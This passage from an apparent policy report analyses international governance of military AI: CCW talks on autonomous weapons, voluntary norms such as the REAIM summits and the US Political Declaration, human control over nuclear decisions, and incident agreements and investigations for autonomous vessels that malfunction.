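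*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that seven countries from different regions proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of the talks.

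On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's disarmament committee. The first such resolution won 164 votes at the same stage in 2023, so the majority is large but has not grown. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty does. A better measure of support for a treaty is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the Review Conference, although the count comes from a campaign and may include states outside the CCW.

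The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. On the third day, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve human control over the use of force. Russia and, according to JURIST, the United States blocked a treaty mandate, so the GGE has two years to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal form is undecided.

Ziegler fairly calls this a minimal consensus. Moving from "elements of an instrument" to an instrument is some progress, and diplomats can draft the same sentences whether they call the work elaborating or negotiating. But opponents can take part for two years without committing to anything, and any one of them can then refuse a binding form.

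### Whether anyone could check compliance

Compliance with rules on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than compliance with limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. A drone that needs a pilot may look identical to one that does not, and its owner can make it autonomous by loading different software. Even if inspectors watched a drone complete 300 trials without a mistake, the state could still change its software afterwards.

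Access to the software would be of limited help, because nobody can tell from a neural network's parameters how it will behave in conditions such as snow. States are also unlikely to grant that access. Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated for the record that nothing in it should require sharing source code or training data, and other arms producers would probably take the same view.

The proposed rules differ in what an outsider could find out.

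| Rule | Evidence needed | Could an outsider get it? |
|---|---|---|
| No use when the user cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Test results, and what the commander knew | Hardly ever |
| New legal review after a modification | Software versions and dates of reviews | Only from the state |
| No targeting of people | Target types stored in the weapon, or a pattern of strikes | Sometimes |
| Only objectives military by nature | What the weapon hit, and whether a person chose it | The first often, the second seldom |

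Wreckage can provide some of this information. Ukrainian specialists read the target types from the Zaporizhzhia drones because the data was unencrypted, but a manufacturer can easily encrypt it in the next model.

A state that wanted to prove its compliance could also deposit a digital fingerprint of the approved software with a neutral body before using the weapon. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the program, and it changes if anyone alters the program. After a disputed strike, the state could show that the software it had kept matched the fingerprint, and produce logs of the kind the Utrecht researchers suggested. This would protect the state's secrets, since nobody can reconstruct the program from the fingerprint, but it would not prove that the weapon ran that version or that the version was any good.

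Few rules in the law of war provide for inspections, and the CCW's ban on blinding lasers does not. The ban is an encouraging but limited precedent for rules on autonomous weapons, because states gave up blinding lasers before armies widely used them, whereas autonomous drones are already valuable at the front.

A common objection to unverifiable treaties is that honest states obey while others cheat. This objection is weaker for a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects than for a ban on targeting people. The first ban is the hardest for outsiders to check, but a careful army would partly follow it anyway, because such weapons may hit its own troops. That self-interest protects enemy civilians much less reliably. Under a ban on targeting people, an army would give up something that works, so it would be more tempted to cheat.

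### A treaty without the major military powers

States that want binding rules need not wait for consensus. They could negotiate a treaty among themselves, or the General Assembly could adopt one by vote. The Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the text. China abstained in that vote but joined the treaty in 2020, so a power that stays out at first may join later.

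Singapore doubts that this would work for LAWS. It told the preparatory meeting that a treaty could hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them elsewhere. South Korea and India fear that competing sets of rules would develop.

The treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions are the closest precedents. Willing governments negotiated both outside the CCW, in 1997 and 2008, and the United States, Russia and China joined neither. The mine treaty still attracted more than 160 parties and made the weapon disreputable in many countries that had used it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because of the threat from Russia, which suggests that such a ban is weakest where states expect to fight a non-member.

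A stigma would be harder to create for autonomous weapons than for mines. Mines are easy to recognise, and their victims are visible for decades. A drone that chose its own target leaves the same crater as a piloted one, so its owner can falsely claim that it had a pilot.

A treaty among willing states could still restore the paragraphs the GGE dropped, including the ban on making and transferring unlawful weapons. Members that produce components could then refuse to supply them for such weapons, and members allied with the United States would have to decide which joint operations they could take part in. Resale would weaken the export rules, as the American minicomputers in Russian drones show, and the treaty would not bind Russia in Ukraine.

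For now, the possibility of such a treaty may be more useful than the treaty itself. Russia called discussion of LAWS in other forums counterproductive, so it apparently prefers a process in which it has a veto. Supporters can use that preference to press Russia to compromise if they are plainly ready to leave that process when the mandate ends in 2028. Russia has little reason to compromise if they intend to accept another extension.

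## Voluntary norms on military AI

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover most military AI, whichever states joined it. Maven falls outside the GGE's text because a person approves its recommended targets. The text also excludes language models that summarise intelligence, command software that suggests where to send a brigade, and programs that classify radar echoes as possible missiles. An error in any of these systems can still kill people or start a crisis.

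Since 2023, governments have tried to cover this wider field with voluntary norms.

### The Political Declaration

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023, and a revised text took effect that November. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* reproduces its definition of AI, which is broad enough to include software that only makes recommendations. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) summarises the measures, of which there are ten. Four of them bear directly on unexpected behaviour. Endorsing states agree that they should:

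- give each military AI capability explicit, well-defined uses
- test it within those uses throughout its life, and monitor any system that keeps learning so that its critical safety features do not degrade
- train the people who use it to understand its limits and resist automation bias
- build in ways to detect unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour

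Much of this wording comes from AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, and Directive 3000.09 contains similar language. The United States was mostly asking others to adopt its own rules, so Washington had little to change in order to follow the declaration. The declaration was still useful to defence ministries with no policy of their own. Unlike the directive, it also applies to software that is not a weapon.

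In November 2023, 45 countries joined the US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea but not China, Wang reported for the South China Morning Post. The total was 47 about a week later, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023), and 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). At that meeting, the endorsing states planned three working groups, and the United States, Canada, Portugal, Austria and Bahrain were to share the job of chairing them.

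The United States has since suspended its efforts on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026). The text remains in place, and the other four chairs could continue the work. But the declaration was valuable in large part because the strongest military power promoted it, and smaller armed forces will find it easier to neglect now that the United States has stopped doing so.

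### Three summits

The REAIM summits bring companies, academics and campaigners together with governments. Each has ended with a document that states could endorse. The Call to Action from The Hague in 2023 warned that adopting AI without enough testing could cause inadvertent harm, and that adopting it too late could put a country at a military disadvantage. Afina notes that the 2024 Blueprint for Action from Seoul called for safeguards against malfunctions and unintended consequences.

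The most detailed document is REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), from the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. It recommends that decision-support systems support human judgement, not replace it. It also recommends that states link each system to the uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails, and set up ways to report and learn from incidents. States should also train operators before a system enters use, and consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the risk of unintended escalation.

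The commitments vary a lot in strength. The endorsers use "promote" for testing and "maintain" for audit trails, both of which a ministry can be seen to do. On unexpected behaviour itself, they commit only to "recognise the need to consider the potential risks around unanticipated, emergent behaviours", which a government could do with very little effort.

| Text | Date | Support | United States | China | Russia |
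|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague | February 2023 | Over 50 states | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political Declaration | November 2023 | 54 states by March 2024 | Endorsed, work now suspended | Stayed out | Stayed out |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul | September 2024 | Over 60 states | Endorsed | Stayed out | Not invited |
| General Assembly resolution 80/58 | December 2025 | Large majority | Against | In favour | Against |
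| Pathways to Action, A Coruña | February 2026 | 45 states | Stayed out | Stayed out | Not invited |

Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* reports that only 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 states. France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom are the only nuclear-armed states among them. Poland and the three Baltic states, which recently left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of the threat from Russia, have not endorsed the declaration. Fear of Russia can't fully explain their absence, because Finland also left that treaty and still endorsed the declaration, as did Ukraine.

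*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by the Singapore research school RSIS, attributes the drop in support partly to the summit's delay from 2025 and to worsening US relations with China and Europe. It rejects the suggestion that the General Assembly's parallel work drew states away, on the grounds that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsor both processes. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a government that prefers to deal with the subject at the UN may decline to endorse a summit document whoever sponsors the UN resolution. Afina found that many governments do prefer the UN.

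Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites an analyst, Jin, who thinks China stayed out because "responsible use" is vague and because nothing in the framework offsets the advantage of countries that already lead in the technology. Jin's explanation is not an official one, and the point about vagueness is hard to reconcile with China's endorsement of the Call to Action in 2023, which was no more precise.

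RSIS wondered in February whether there would be a fourth summit at all. Kenya has since announced one, in Nairobi in April 2027.

### The Global Commission's report

The Netherlands launched a Global Commission on REAIM at the first summit. It had 17 commissioners under Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. They included Kenneth Payne, who ran the nuclear crisis games between language models, and Michael Horowitz, who had overseen policy on autonomous weapons at the Pentagon.

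GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into their own institutions, as well as the machine, from the earliest stage. For example, the language model that dropped words like "unconfirmed" from intelligence summaries would probably have passed a check once it was finished. The developer, the integrator and the armed force could have noticed the problem if they had gone through the intended use together before anyone built the tool.

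According to RSIS, the A Coruña document took up two of the commission's five core recommendations: grounding military AI in law and ethics, and adopting national policies that guarantee human responsibility. It left out the other three: a permanent dialogue mechanism, a central network of experts, and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. RSIS suggests that states were wary of paying for new institutions. If so, they passed over the cheapest way for one armed force to tell others about a fault they could also encounter.

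### What governments asked for in 2025

The five regional consultations that Afina summarises took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, some partly online. Governments' concerns differed by region. The Latin American and Caribbean meeting, for example, also covered policing, border security and organised crime. But several concerns came up in all five, including AI-enabled weapons reaching armed groups, escalation involving nuclear-armed states, the combination of AI with cyber operations, and insecure supply chains.

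Participants wanted practical tools and guidance for applying existing principles, from procurement to maintenance, rather than more principles. Many lacked the experts, data and infrastructure to apply them. A state that cannot test a foreign supplier's model has to rely on the supplier's account of how it behaves, so a norm that calls for rigorous testing does little for that state unless it gets help with testing. Participants also wanted neutral channels for dealing with companies and other governments.

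The consultations included a tabletop exercise in which participants followed fictional AI systems from procurement through use to later review. The exercise reinforced the importance of user interfaces, procurement rules and record-keeping, which rarely get much attention at summits.

Governments reported progress since 2024, such as new defence AI policies and better procurement and legal review. Afina credits the regional dialogue with a "catalytic effect". That is possible, but many of these governments might have written such policies anyway as their armed forces bought more AI. South Korea and Spain, which hosted the second and third summits, funded the study.

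### The General Assembly

In 2024, UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI and report on them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin) describes the resulting report as the first by a Secretary-General on military AI. Resolution 80/58 of December 2025 then called for three days of informal exchanges about it. *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, 2026) describes these exchanges as the second stage of the process.

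The United States and Russia both opposed resolution 80/58, but only Russia attended the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva. The American government had argued that deciding AI's future at the UN grossly violates national sovereignty.

Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and could lead to errors and malfunctions. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. The Asser Institute (2026), whose researchers took part, welcomed the attention to decision-support systems after years in which autonomous weapons had dominated such meetings.

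Most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. According to Just Security, this is the most realistic option if the group sticks to specific topics. Russia instead proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which decides by consensus. Earlier that year, the United States had kept the Commission from meeting formally by opposing an agenda item on emerging technologies, so Russia risked little with its proposal.

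The Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution on 30 October 2026, with 171 states in favour. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), it provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Only 45 states endorsed the A Coruña document, but it contains recommendations on testing and audit trails.

The United States was absent from the June meeting, but it has reportedly helped fund a centre on AI, peace and security that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened the same month. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre's director, Robin Geiss, said it had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. The centre is drafting voluntary guidelines for companies, whose design decisions Geiss said help determine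 whether military AI is reliable and predictable.

### Who decides on nuclear use

The norm with the highest stakes is that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The first version of the Political Declaration repeated this promise in February 2023, but the version that took effect in November omitted it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Together, the 2022 paper and the Lima statement cover four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

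The two formulas differ in how much of the process they cover.

| Task | Biden and Xi, 2024: "the decision to use" | France, UK and US, 2022: "informing and executing" |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sensor has detected missiles | Not covered | Human involvement, if the task is critical |
| Recommending a response | Not covered | Human involvement, if the task is critical |
| Deciding to launch | Human control | Human control |
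| Carrying out the order | Unclear | Human involvement, if the task is critical |

Suppose an early-warning program reports with 98% confidence that missiles are on their way. A second program uses that report to offer a president three responses, all of them strikes. The president has eight minutes and picks one. Because a human made the decision, both countries have kept to the Lima understanding, even if the missiles do not exist. The understanding does not require anyone to check the alarm first, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

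The 2022 wording is better because it would apply to Petrov's job, but "involvement" is still vague. It could mean an officer who checks raw sensor data, or one who watches a screen and forwards whatever appears on it. Neither wording bans AI from early warning. A complete ban would rule out programs that could prevent a mistake by comparing an alarm with independent evidence.

It is also uncertain how firmly the Lima understanding holds. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it, but Biden left office two months after the meeting, and the understanding rests on a sentence in the two sides' accounts of that meeting, not a treaty. It has some support in US law. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

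Votes at the UN are less encouraging. In November 2025 the disarmament committee approved a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2025). The United States and Russia opposed it, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained when the General Assembly passed it. The votes suggest that nuclear-armed states want to define human control themselves and will resist definitions set by others, though they do not show that any of these states plans to automate a launch.

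RSIS gives the same reason for the absence of a nuclear clause from the A Coruña document. That can only be part of the explanation, because France and the United Kingdom endorsed the document and had already promised human control in stronger terms than Biden and Xi. The two countries may have objected to a binding agreement, or the drafters may have hoped that leaving out the clause would attract the United States and China, neither of which endorsed the document.

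The understanding probably still describes what both governments intend for the final order, since no leader has an obvious reason to give up that power. It is weaker for the steps that come before the order. Geiss warned in October that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", in the nuclear field as elsewhere, and that AI is spreading through early warning and reconnaissance in ways that make it hard to identify where people lose control.

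### How practice makes or weakens a norm

Bode argues that practice with air defences has lowered the standard of human control, which is a reason to look beyond declarations to design and training. An engineer decides how many seconds an operator has to veto a shot, and an instructor teaches the crew to trust the display. After some years the crew's small role seems normal and officials in Geneva describe it as human control, although nobody ever proposed lowering the standard.

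One army's habits become a shared norm only when other armies adopt them, and secrecy slows this. But exports of weapons such as the Patriot, which many countries operate, can help habits spread because the weapons come with their interfaces, manuals and training courses.

Decision-support systems could follow the same path. A hypothetical team of 20 officers, each spending eight hours a day checking targets that software has proposed, could give each target 96 minutes of an officer's time at 100 targets a day. At 340 a day, the American average in the Iran campaign, they would have 28 minutes, and at 1,000 they would have less than ten. With any fixed number of officers, the time per target falls as the number of targets rises, even if the policy that software should support human judgement and not replace it stays the same. A commander under pressure will usually find it easier to ask for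 more targets than for more officers.

Such habits can eventually affect the law. Customary law develops from what states generally do when they believe the law requires or permits it, and lawyers interpret treaties partly by how the parties apply them. IHL requires an attacker to take feasible precautions, so if most armed forces come to spend ten minutes checking a target, a lawyer will struggle to argue that an hour was feasible.

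Practice can also strengthen norms. No treaty among the nuclear-armed states forbids them to use their weapons, but each year since 1945 without nuclear use has made the next use harder to justify. If several armed forces routinely showed operators how uncertain a target-recognition system was and logged how long an officer spent on each target, an inquiry into another force's mistaken strike would have good reason to ask why that force had done neither.

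Procurement and training are therefore better evidence of a government's commitment than its signature. For the same reason, the American suspension of work on the Political Declaration may matter less than the pending replacement of Directive 3000.09. If the new directive keeps the old requirements for testing and deactivation, American practice will continue to support the declaration's norms even without diplomatic work on them.

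### Whether voluntary norms are worth the effort

Voluntary norms have the advantage of speed. The Political Declaration gained 45 endorsements within nine months of its unveiling, while the GGE took more than nine years after its creation to agree on elements for an instrument that may never bind any state. Voluntary texts also covered decision-support software before most treaty negotiators were willing to discuss it.

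Voluntary norms kept the military powers involved in February 2023, when the United States and China endorsed the same document. Three years later neither would endorse its successor, although it was also voluntary. Making a text non-binding evidently isn't enough to bring in a government that dislikes the forum or the subject.

Vague terms do the most harm after something has gone wrong. A government responsible for a mistaken strike could say that its testing had been "appropriate" and its operators suitably trained, and other endorsers would have no standard by which to dispute this. Neither the summit documents nor the Political Declaration creates a body to check compliance. The A Coruña endorsers agreed to share information about policies and legal reviews, but only voluntarily and "where consistent with national security", an exception that a government can always invoke to withhold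 damaging information.

Some lawyers worry that a voluntary text can make existing duties look optional. The A Coruña endorsers "invite" states to uphold international law and to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons. Additional Protocol I already requires more than 170 states to conduct such reviews, so for them the invitation adds nothing and could mislead. However, the document refers to each state's existing obligations, and a voluntary text cannot cancel a treaty. For a state outside the protocol, a public promise to conduct reviews is a small gain.

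So far, the evidence is against the related fear that declarations reduce pressure for a treaty. Austria, Ireland and Norway all endorsed the A Coruña document and, nine months later, demanded a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The United States lost interest in the declaration it had written and also opposed the treaty.

The Nairobi summit could do more good by collecting evidence of what the endorsers have done than by producing a fourth list of principles. RSIS also wants future summits to concentrate on implementation. Each endorser could publish how often its operators reject a decision-support system's recommendations, how many planted errors they catch in training, and whether a supplier's update triggers new tests. Averages across a whole armed force would reveal little to an enemy but would give other governments something to compare. A rejection rate close to zero would be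 a warning that the software had begun to replace operators' judgement rather than support it.

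## Warnings, hotlines and investigations when a system misbehaves

Better testing and training make accidents rarer, but some will still happen close to a rival's forces. The two governments then have a few hours to work out what happened and stop it getting worse. Navies have long experience of this problem, because a warship's captain can start a crisis with one bad decision while far from home and often out of contact.

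### The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped one another, their aircraft passed dangerously close, and both sides made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the negotiators needed only two nine-day sessions because naval staffs conducted the talks and kept them practical and away from political attention. The two sides signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972.

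The agreement, as FAS summarises it, required ships to avoid collisions, keep out of the other side's formations and use recognised international signals when manoeuvring close together. A ship watching another had to stay at a safe distance. Crews could not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots could not perform aerobatics over them. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The agreement put no limit on ships or weapons.

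The navies passed information about incidents through their attachés in the two capitals and met every year to review how the agreement was working. The first meeting led to a protocol, signed in 1973, that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships.

The evidence that the agreement worked is encouraging but limited. According to FAS, US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer since the early 1970s. This is one official's judgement, not a count. But a general easing of tensions can't easily explain the decline, because US-Soviet relations were very bad in the early 1980s. The agreement did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ones in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

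The two governments went further in June 1989 with the *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities* (1990), which aimed to make incidents between their armed forces in general less likely.

China and the United States set up their own consultations on maritime safety in January 1998, according to FAS's *Incidents at Sea Agreements*, and added rules for encounters at sea and in the air in 2014. CNAS points out that incidents between them have continued. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended the maritime talks for well over a year.

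Still, such agreements can limit the damage when they fail to prevent a clash. When Indian and Chinese soldiers fought on their disputed border in 2020, both sides generally avoided using firearms, as agreements from 1996 and 2005 required. CNAS thinks this probably reduced deaths.

### An agreement for autonomous systems

In 2021, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled partly on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. It would set rules for how uncrewed ships, aircraft and vehicles behave near other states' forces, provide for notice before states deploy them in disputed areas, and give armed forces a way to consult each other, possibly including a hotline. CNAS offered it as an idea to examine and did not formally recommend it.

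The proposal's main attraction is that outsiders could check compliance. A foreign navy can see whether a drone boat keeps its distance, even though it cannot inspect the boat's software.

CNAS prefers rules that states would follow out of self-interest. For example, a government could announce that its uncrewed vessels will fire back if fired upon. If every government did this and no vessel fired first, the vessels could all patrol the same waters safely. But this works only if the software can tell whether someone has fired. If the software on two vessels misidentified a flash as gunfire, the vessels could sink each other while following the rule.

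The supporting measures have difficulties of their own:

- Advance notice of a patrol tells a rival what to expect, but also where to find a vessel that it might like to capture.
- Paint, lights or a radio signal could mark a vessel as autonomous. Owners might use the marks dishonestly, and "levels of autonomy" are hard to convey for a vessel with several modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated systems, so a stranger could easily misread a mark.
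- States could keep autonomous systems out of demilitarised zones, airliners' flight paths or overlapping territorial claims. The places where this would help most are often those where a government fears that staying away would weaken its claim.
- Armed forces could publish how they test AI without publishing results, and civilian scientists could do safety research together. The objection is that a rival might use what it learned to build more effective weapons.

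A mark would be more useful if it gave an instruction, such as "Nobody aboard, keep 500 metres away", instead of a level of autonomy, because the instruction is much harder to misunderstand. The strength of the objection to sharing safety practice depends on what states share. A method for checking that a vessel won't fire on a passing patrol boat would give a rival very little advantage in a war.

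All these measures are likely to work better in peacetime than in war. CNAS gives the example of submarines in the First World War. Navies abandoned the older rules on capturing merchant ships because they required a submarine to surface, which exposed it to attack. A rule that makes an uncrewed vessel wait for the enemy to shoot first would probably not last long in wartime.

### One shot, with and without the measures

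Suppose State A sends armed uncrewed vessels to patrol a fishing bank that State B also claims. At 2.10 one morning, a patrol boat from State B comes within 100 metres of one of the vessels to read its hull number and switches on a searchlight. The vessel's software classifies the light as a muzzle flash and opens fire, killing three of the patrol boat's crew.

If the two states have no agreement, each blames the other in its first report, as in the earlier reef example, and the patrol boat's captain can't tell whether anyone is aboard the vessel.

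With the measures in place, State A would have given notice of the patrol four days earlier, and State B would have told its crews to stay 500 metres from the marked vessels and keep their searchlights off them. That would normally have prevented the shooting, which depended on both the distance and the light. But suppose the captain had missed the instruction and approached anyway.

| Time | Without the measures | With the measures |
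|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | B believes that a crew fired on its boat | B recognises the mark and the announced route, so it knows that nobody aboard chose to fire |
| 2.20 | B rings A's embassy, where the night duty officer knows nothing | B reports the deaths on the hotline and asks A to stop its vessels |
| 2.25 | A reads that its vessel came under attack | A reads the same message, but has B's account and a reason to check the video |
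| 2.35 | A's second vessel continues its scheduled patrol towards the bank | A orders every vessel of that type to hold fire and return, and tells B where to find any that it cannot reach |
| 3.15 | B takes the second vessel for a reinforcement | B sees the second vessel turn back |
| 4.00 | A frigate from B sinks the second vessel | B keeps its frigate away from the bank |
| 6.00 | A finds the searchlight on the video, but has now lost a vessel to a deliberate attack | A sends B the video and proposes an inquiry |

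State A's call at 2.35 does the most to prevent a second clash. At that point State A does not know whether its vessel malfunctioned, so claiming a malfunction would be unwise. It can honestly tell State B that nobody at headquarters ordered the shot, that it is recalling the other vessels and that it will keep the records. Sharing the positions of uncrewed vessels out of radio contact matters too, because they will carry on with their missions whatever the two governments agree.

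The measures could still fail. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. State B might also retaliate even if it accepts that the shooting was an accident, because three of its sailors are dead and its public is angry.

In spring 2026, the United States and China had a near miss over a false intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes the report, which alleged that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an American analyst had used a language model to produce the report, and the US military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Rules on marking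 vessels and keeping safe distances at sea would not have prevented the near miss, because the error was made in an office. A call to ask about the cargo might have helped if the Americans had been willing to believe the answer.

### Why a rival should believe it was a malfunction

A state that attacked deliberately could claim a malfunction as easily as one that had a real accident, so the claim alone is almost no evidence of an accident. The state's next actions are better evidence, particularly if they require it to give something up.

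In the earlier crisis calculation, a lone shot was five times as likely to be deliberate as accidental, an 83% probability of intent. Suppose 90% of states that had suffered an accident would recall every vessel of that type within the hour, but only 10% of attackers would. After a recall, the odds of intent fall from 5:1 to 5:9, and the probability falls to about 36%. These percentages are invented, but they show why it is worth agreeing beforehand on a response that an innocent state would make and an attacker would prefer to avoid.

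A recall is less reassuring if the attacker wanted only a limited provocation. State A could have its vessel shoot at one of State B's patrol boats, then express regret, withdraw the vessel for a week and see whether State B's boats still came near the bank. If they stayed away, State A would have gained from the supposed accident.

The best protection is to apply the same consequences whatever the cause. An agreement could require the owner to recall the vessels, pay compensation and accept the return of the other side's patrols whether or not anyone meant to shoot. State A would then gain much less by lying, and State B could get a remedy without first establishing whether the shooting was deliberate.

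Repeated accidents should also make it less credible for State A to blame a malfunction. If its vessels fire by mistake on one patrol in 1,000, the chance of three independent accidents in 100 patrols is less than 1 in 6,000. A shared fault could cause all three, but only if State A left the vessels at sea after the first accident. By then State A has either lied or been very careless, and State B can reasonably demand more than an apology.

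### What evidence a state could share

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI makes it harder for governments to clear up a misunderstanding. Governments normally exchange evidence until they agree on an explanation, but an AI failure may have no simple explanation, and the owner can't guarantee that it won't happen again. They contrast this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, whose inspectors could tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical by measuring neutrons. No comparable test exists for harmful behaviour in software.

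That is a serious obstacle to verifying a ban on some kind of AI, but investigating an incident is easier. The two states only need to establish what the vessel did in one minute on one night, not how it will behave in every situation, and much of the evidence is ordinary.

| Evidence | What it could show | What it might reveal | How the owner could limit that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video from the minute before the shot | The searchlight, and that nobody fired at the vessel | How well the sensors see | Share a lower-resolution copy |
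| The software's classification log | That it labelled the light as gunfire | The thresholds for opening fire | Share the label and the time only |
| Messages between headquarters and the vessel | Whether anyone ordered the shot | Codes and procedures | Let a neutral inspector read them |
| A working copy of the software | Whether it would fire again on the same input | Almost everything | Run it in a sealed test |

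In a sealed test, State A would load the software onto a computer it controls, and engineers from both sides would feed in the recorded sensor data. If the program classified the searchlight as gunfire again, State B would have good evidence of a real fault without seeing the code. State B should also be allowed to try other inputs, such as the same scene without the searchlight, because State A could otherwise prepare a program that fires on anything.

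A replay can't rule out that State A installed faulty software on purpose, or that somebody sent the vessel an order and then deleted the record. To guard against deletion, the vessel could send a digital fingerprint of its log to a neutral body every few minutes, so that any later change would show. The fingerprints wouldn't reveal an order that never went through the logged system. State B should also keep its own evidence, since the patrol boat's cameras may show when the searchlight came on.

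Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree in advance which logs, code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) they would open to inspection. They are right that this should be settled early, because after people have died, each government will want to share whatever helps its case. Engineers also need to know which logs are required before they build a vessel, so that they can design it to record them and store copies elsewhere in case it sinks.

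### Investigation and compensation

Who runs an inquiry affects whether the other side believes its findings. After an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in 2022, Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India investigated alone and blamed three of its own officers. That finding may well be correct, but a joint inquiry would have given Pakistan more reason to accept it. It would also have required India to discuss its missile procedures with the country the missiles are meant to be used against.

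As a practical compromise, the owner could investigate its own system while a few agreed outsiders watch the sealed test and read the messages. The owner could give a preliminary report within days and a fuller one within months. An annual meeting like those under the 1972 agreement could also review near misses, since a vessel that aimed at a patrol boat without firing may have the same fault as one that fired.

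States can agree on compensation without agreeing on blame. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million for the victims' families, without accepting legal liability. A settlement reached eight years later comes too late to help in a crisis, but two states could agree on the terms of such payments before any incident.

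### Whether the state is responsible for an error in self-defence

The settlement ended Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, so the judges never ruled on whether a mistake can excuse an attack. The law is still unsettled, and there is hardly any state practice involving AI.

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other. Its exception for self-defence applies "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, State A broke the law, however careful it was, because nobody had attacked its vessel. On a more lenient reading, a state does not break the law if its mistake was honest and objectively reasonable. The United States suggested something like this after the airliner was lost, and several other states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to agree. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic has tentatively supported a narrow version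 for defensive reactions made with no time to deliberate.

The lenient reading is a little awkward to apply to an autonomous vessel because software has no honest belief to assess. The question must be whether the people who built, tested and deployed the software acted reasonably. State A would struggle to defend its conduct if it had never tested the software against a searchlight, since patrol boats use them every night. It would have a much better case if the software had passed thousands of trials with searchlights and then failed because of a freak reflection. State A should also bear the burden of proof, since it holds most of the evidence and could otherwise escape responsibility by withholding it.

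A state also owes some care after the accident. A reasonable state would take the vessels out of service and retest them, so a state that did not could hardly excuse a second shooting caused by the same fault.

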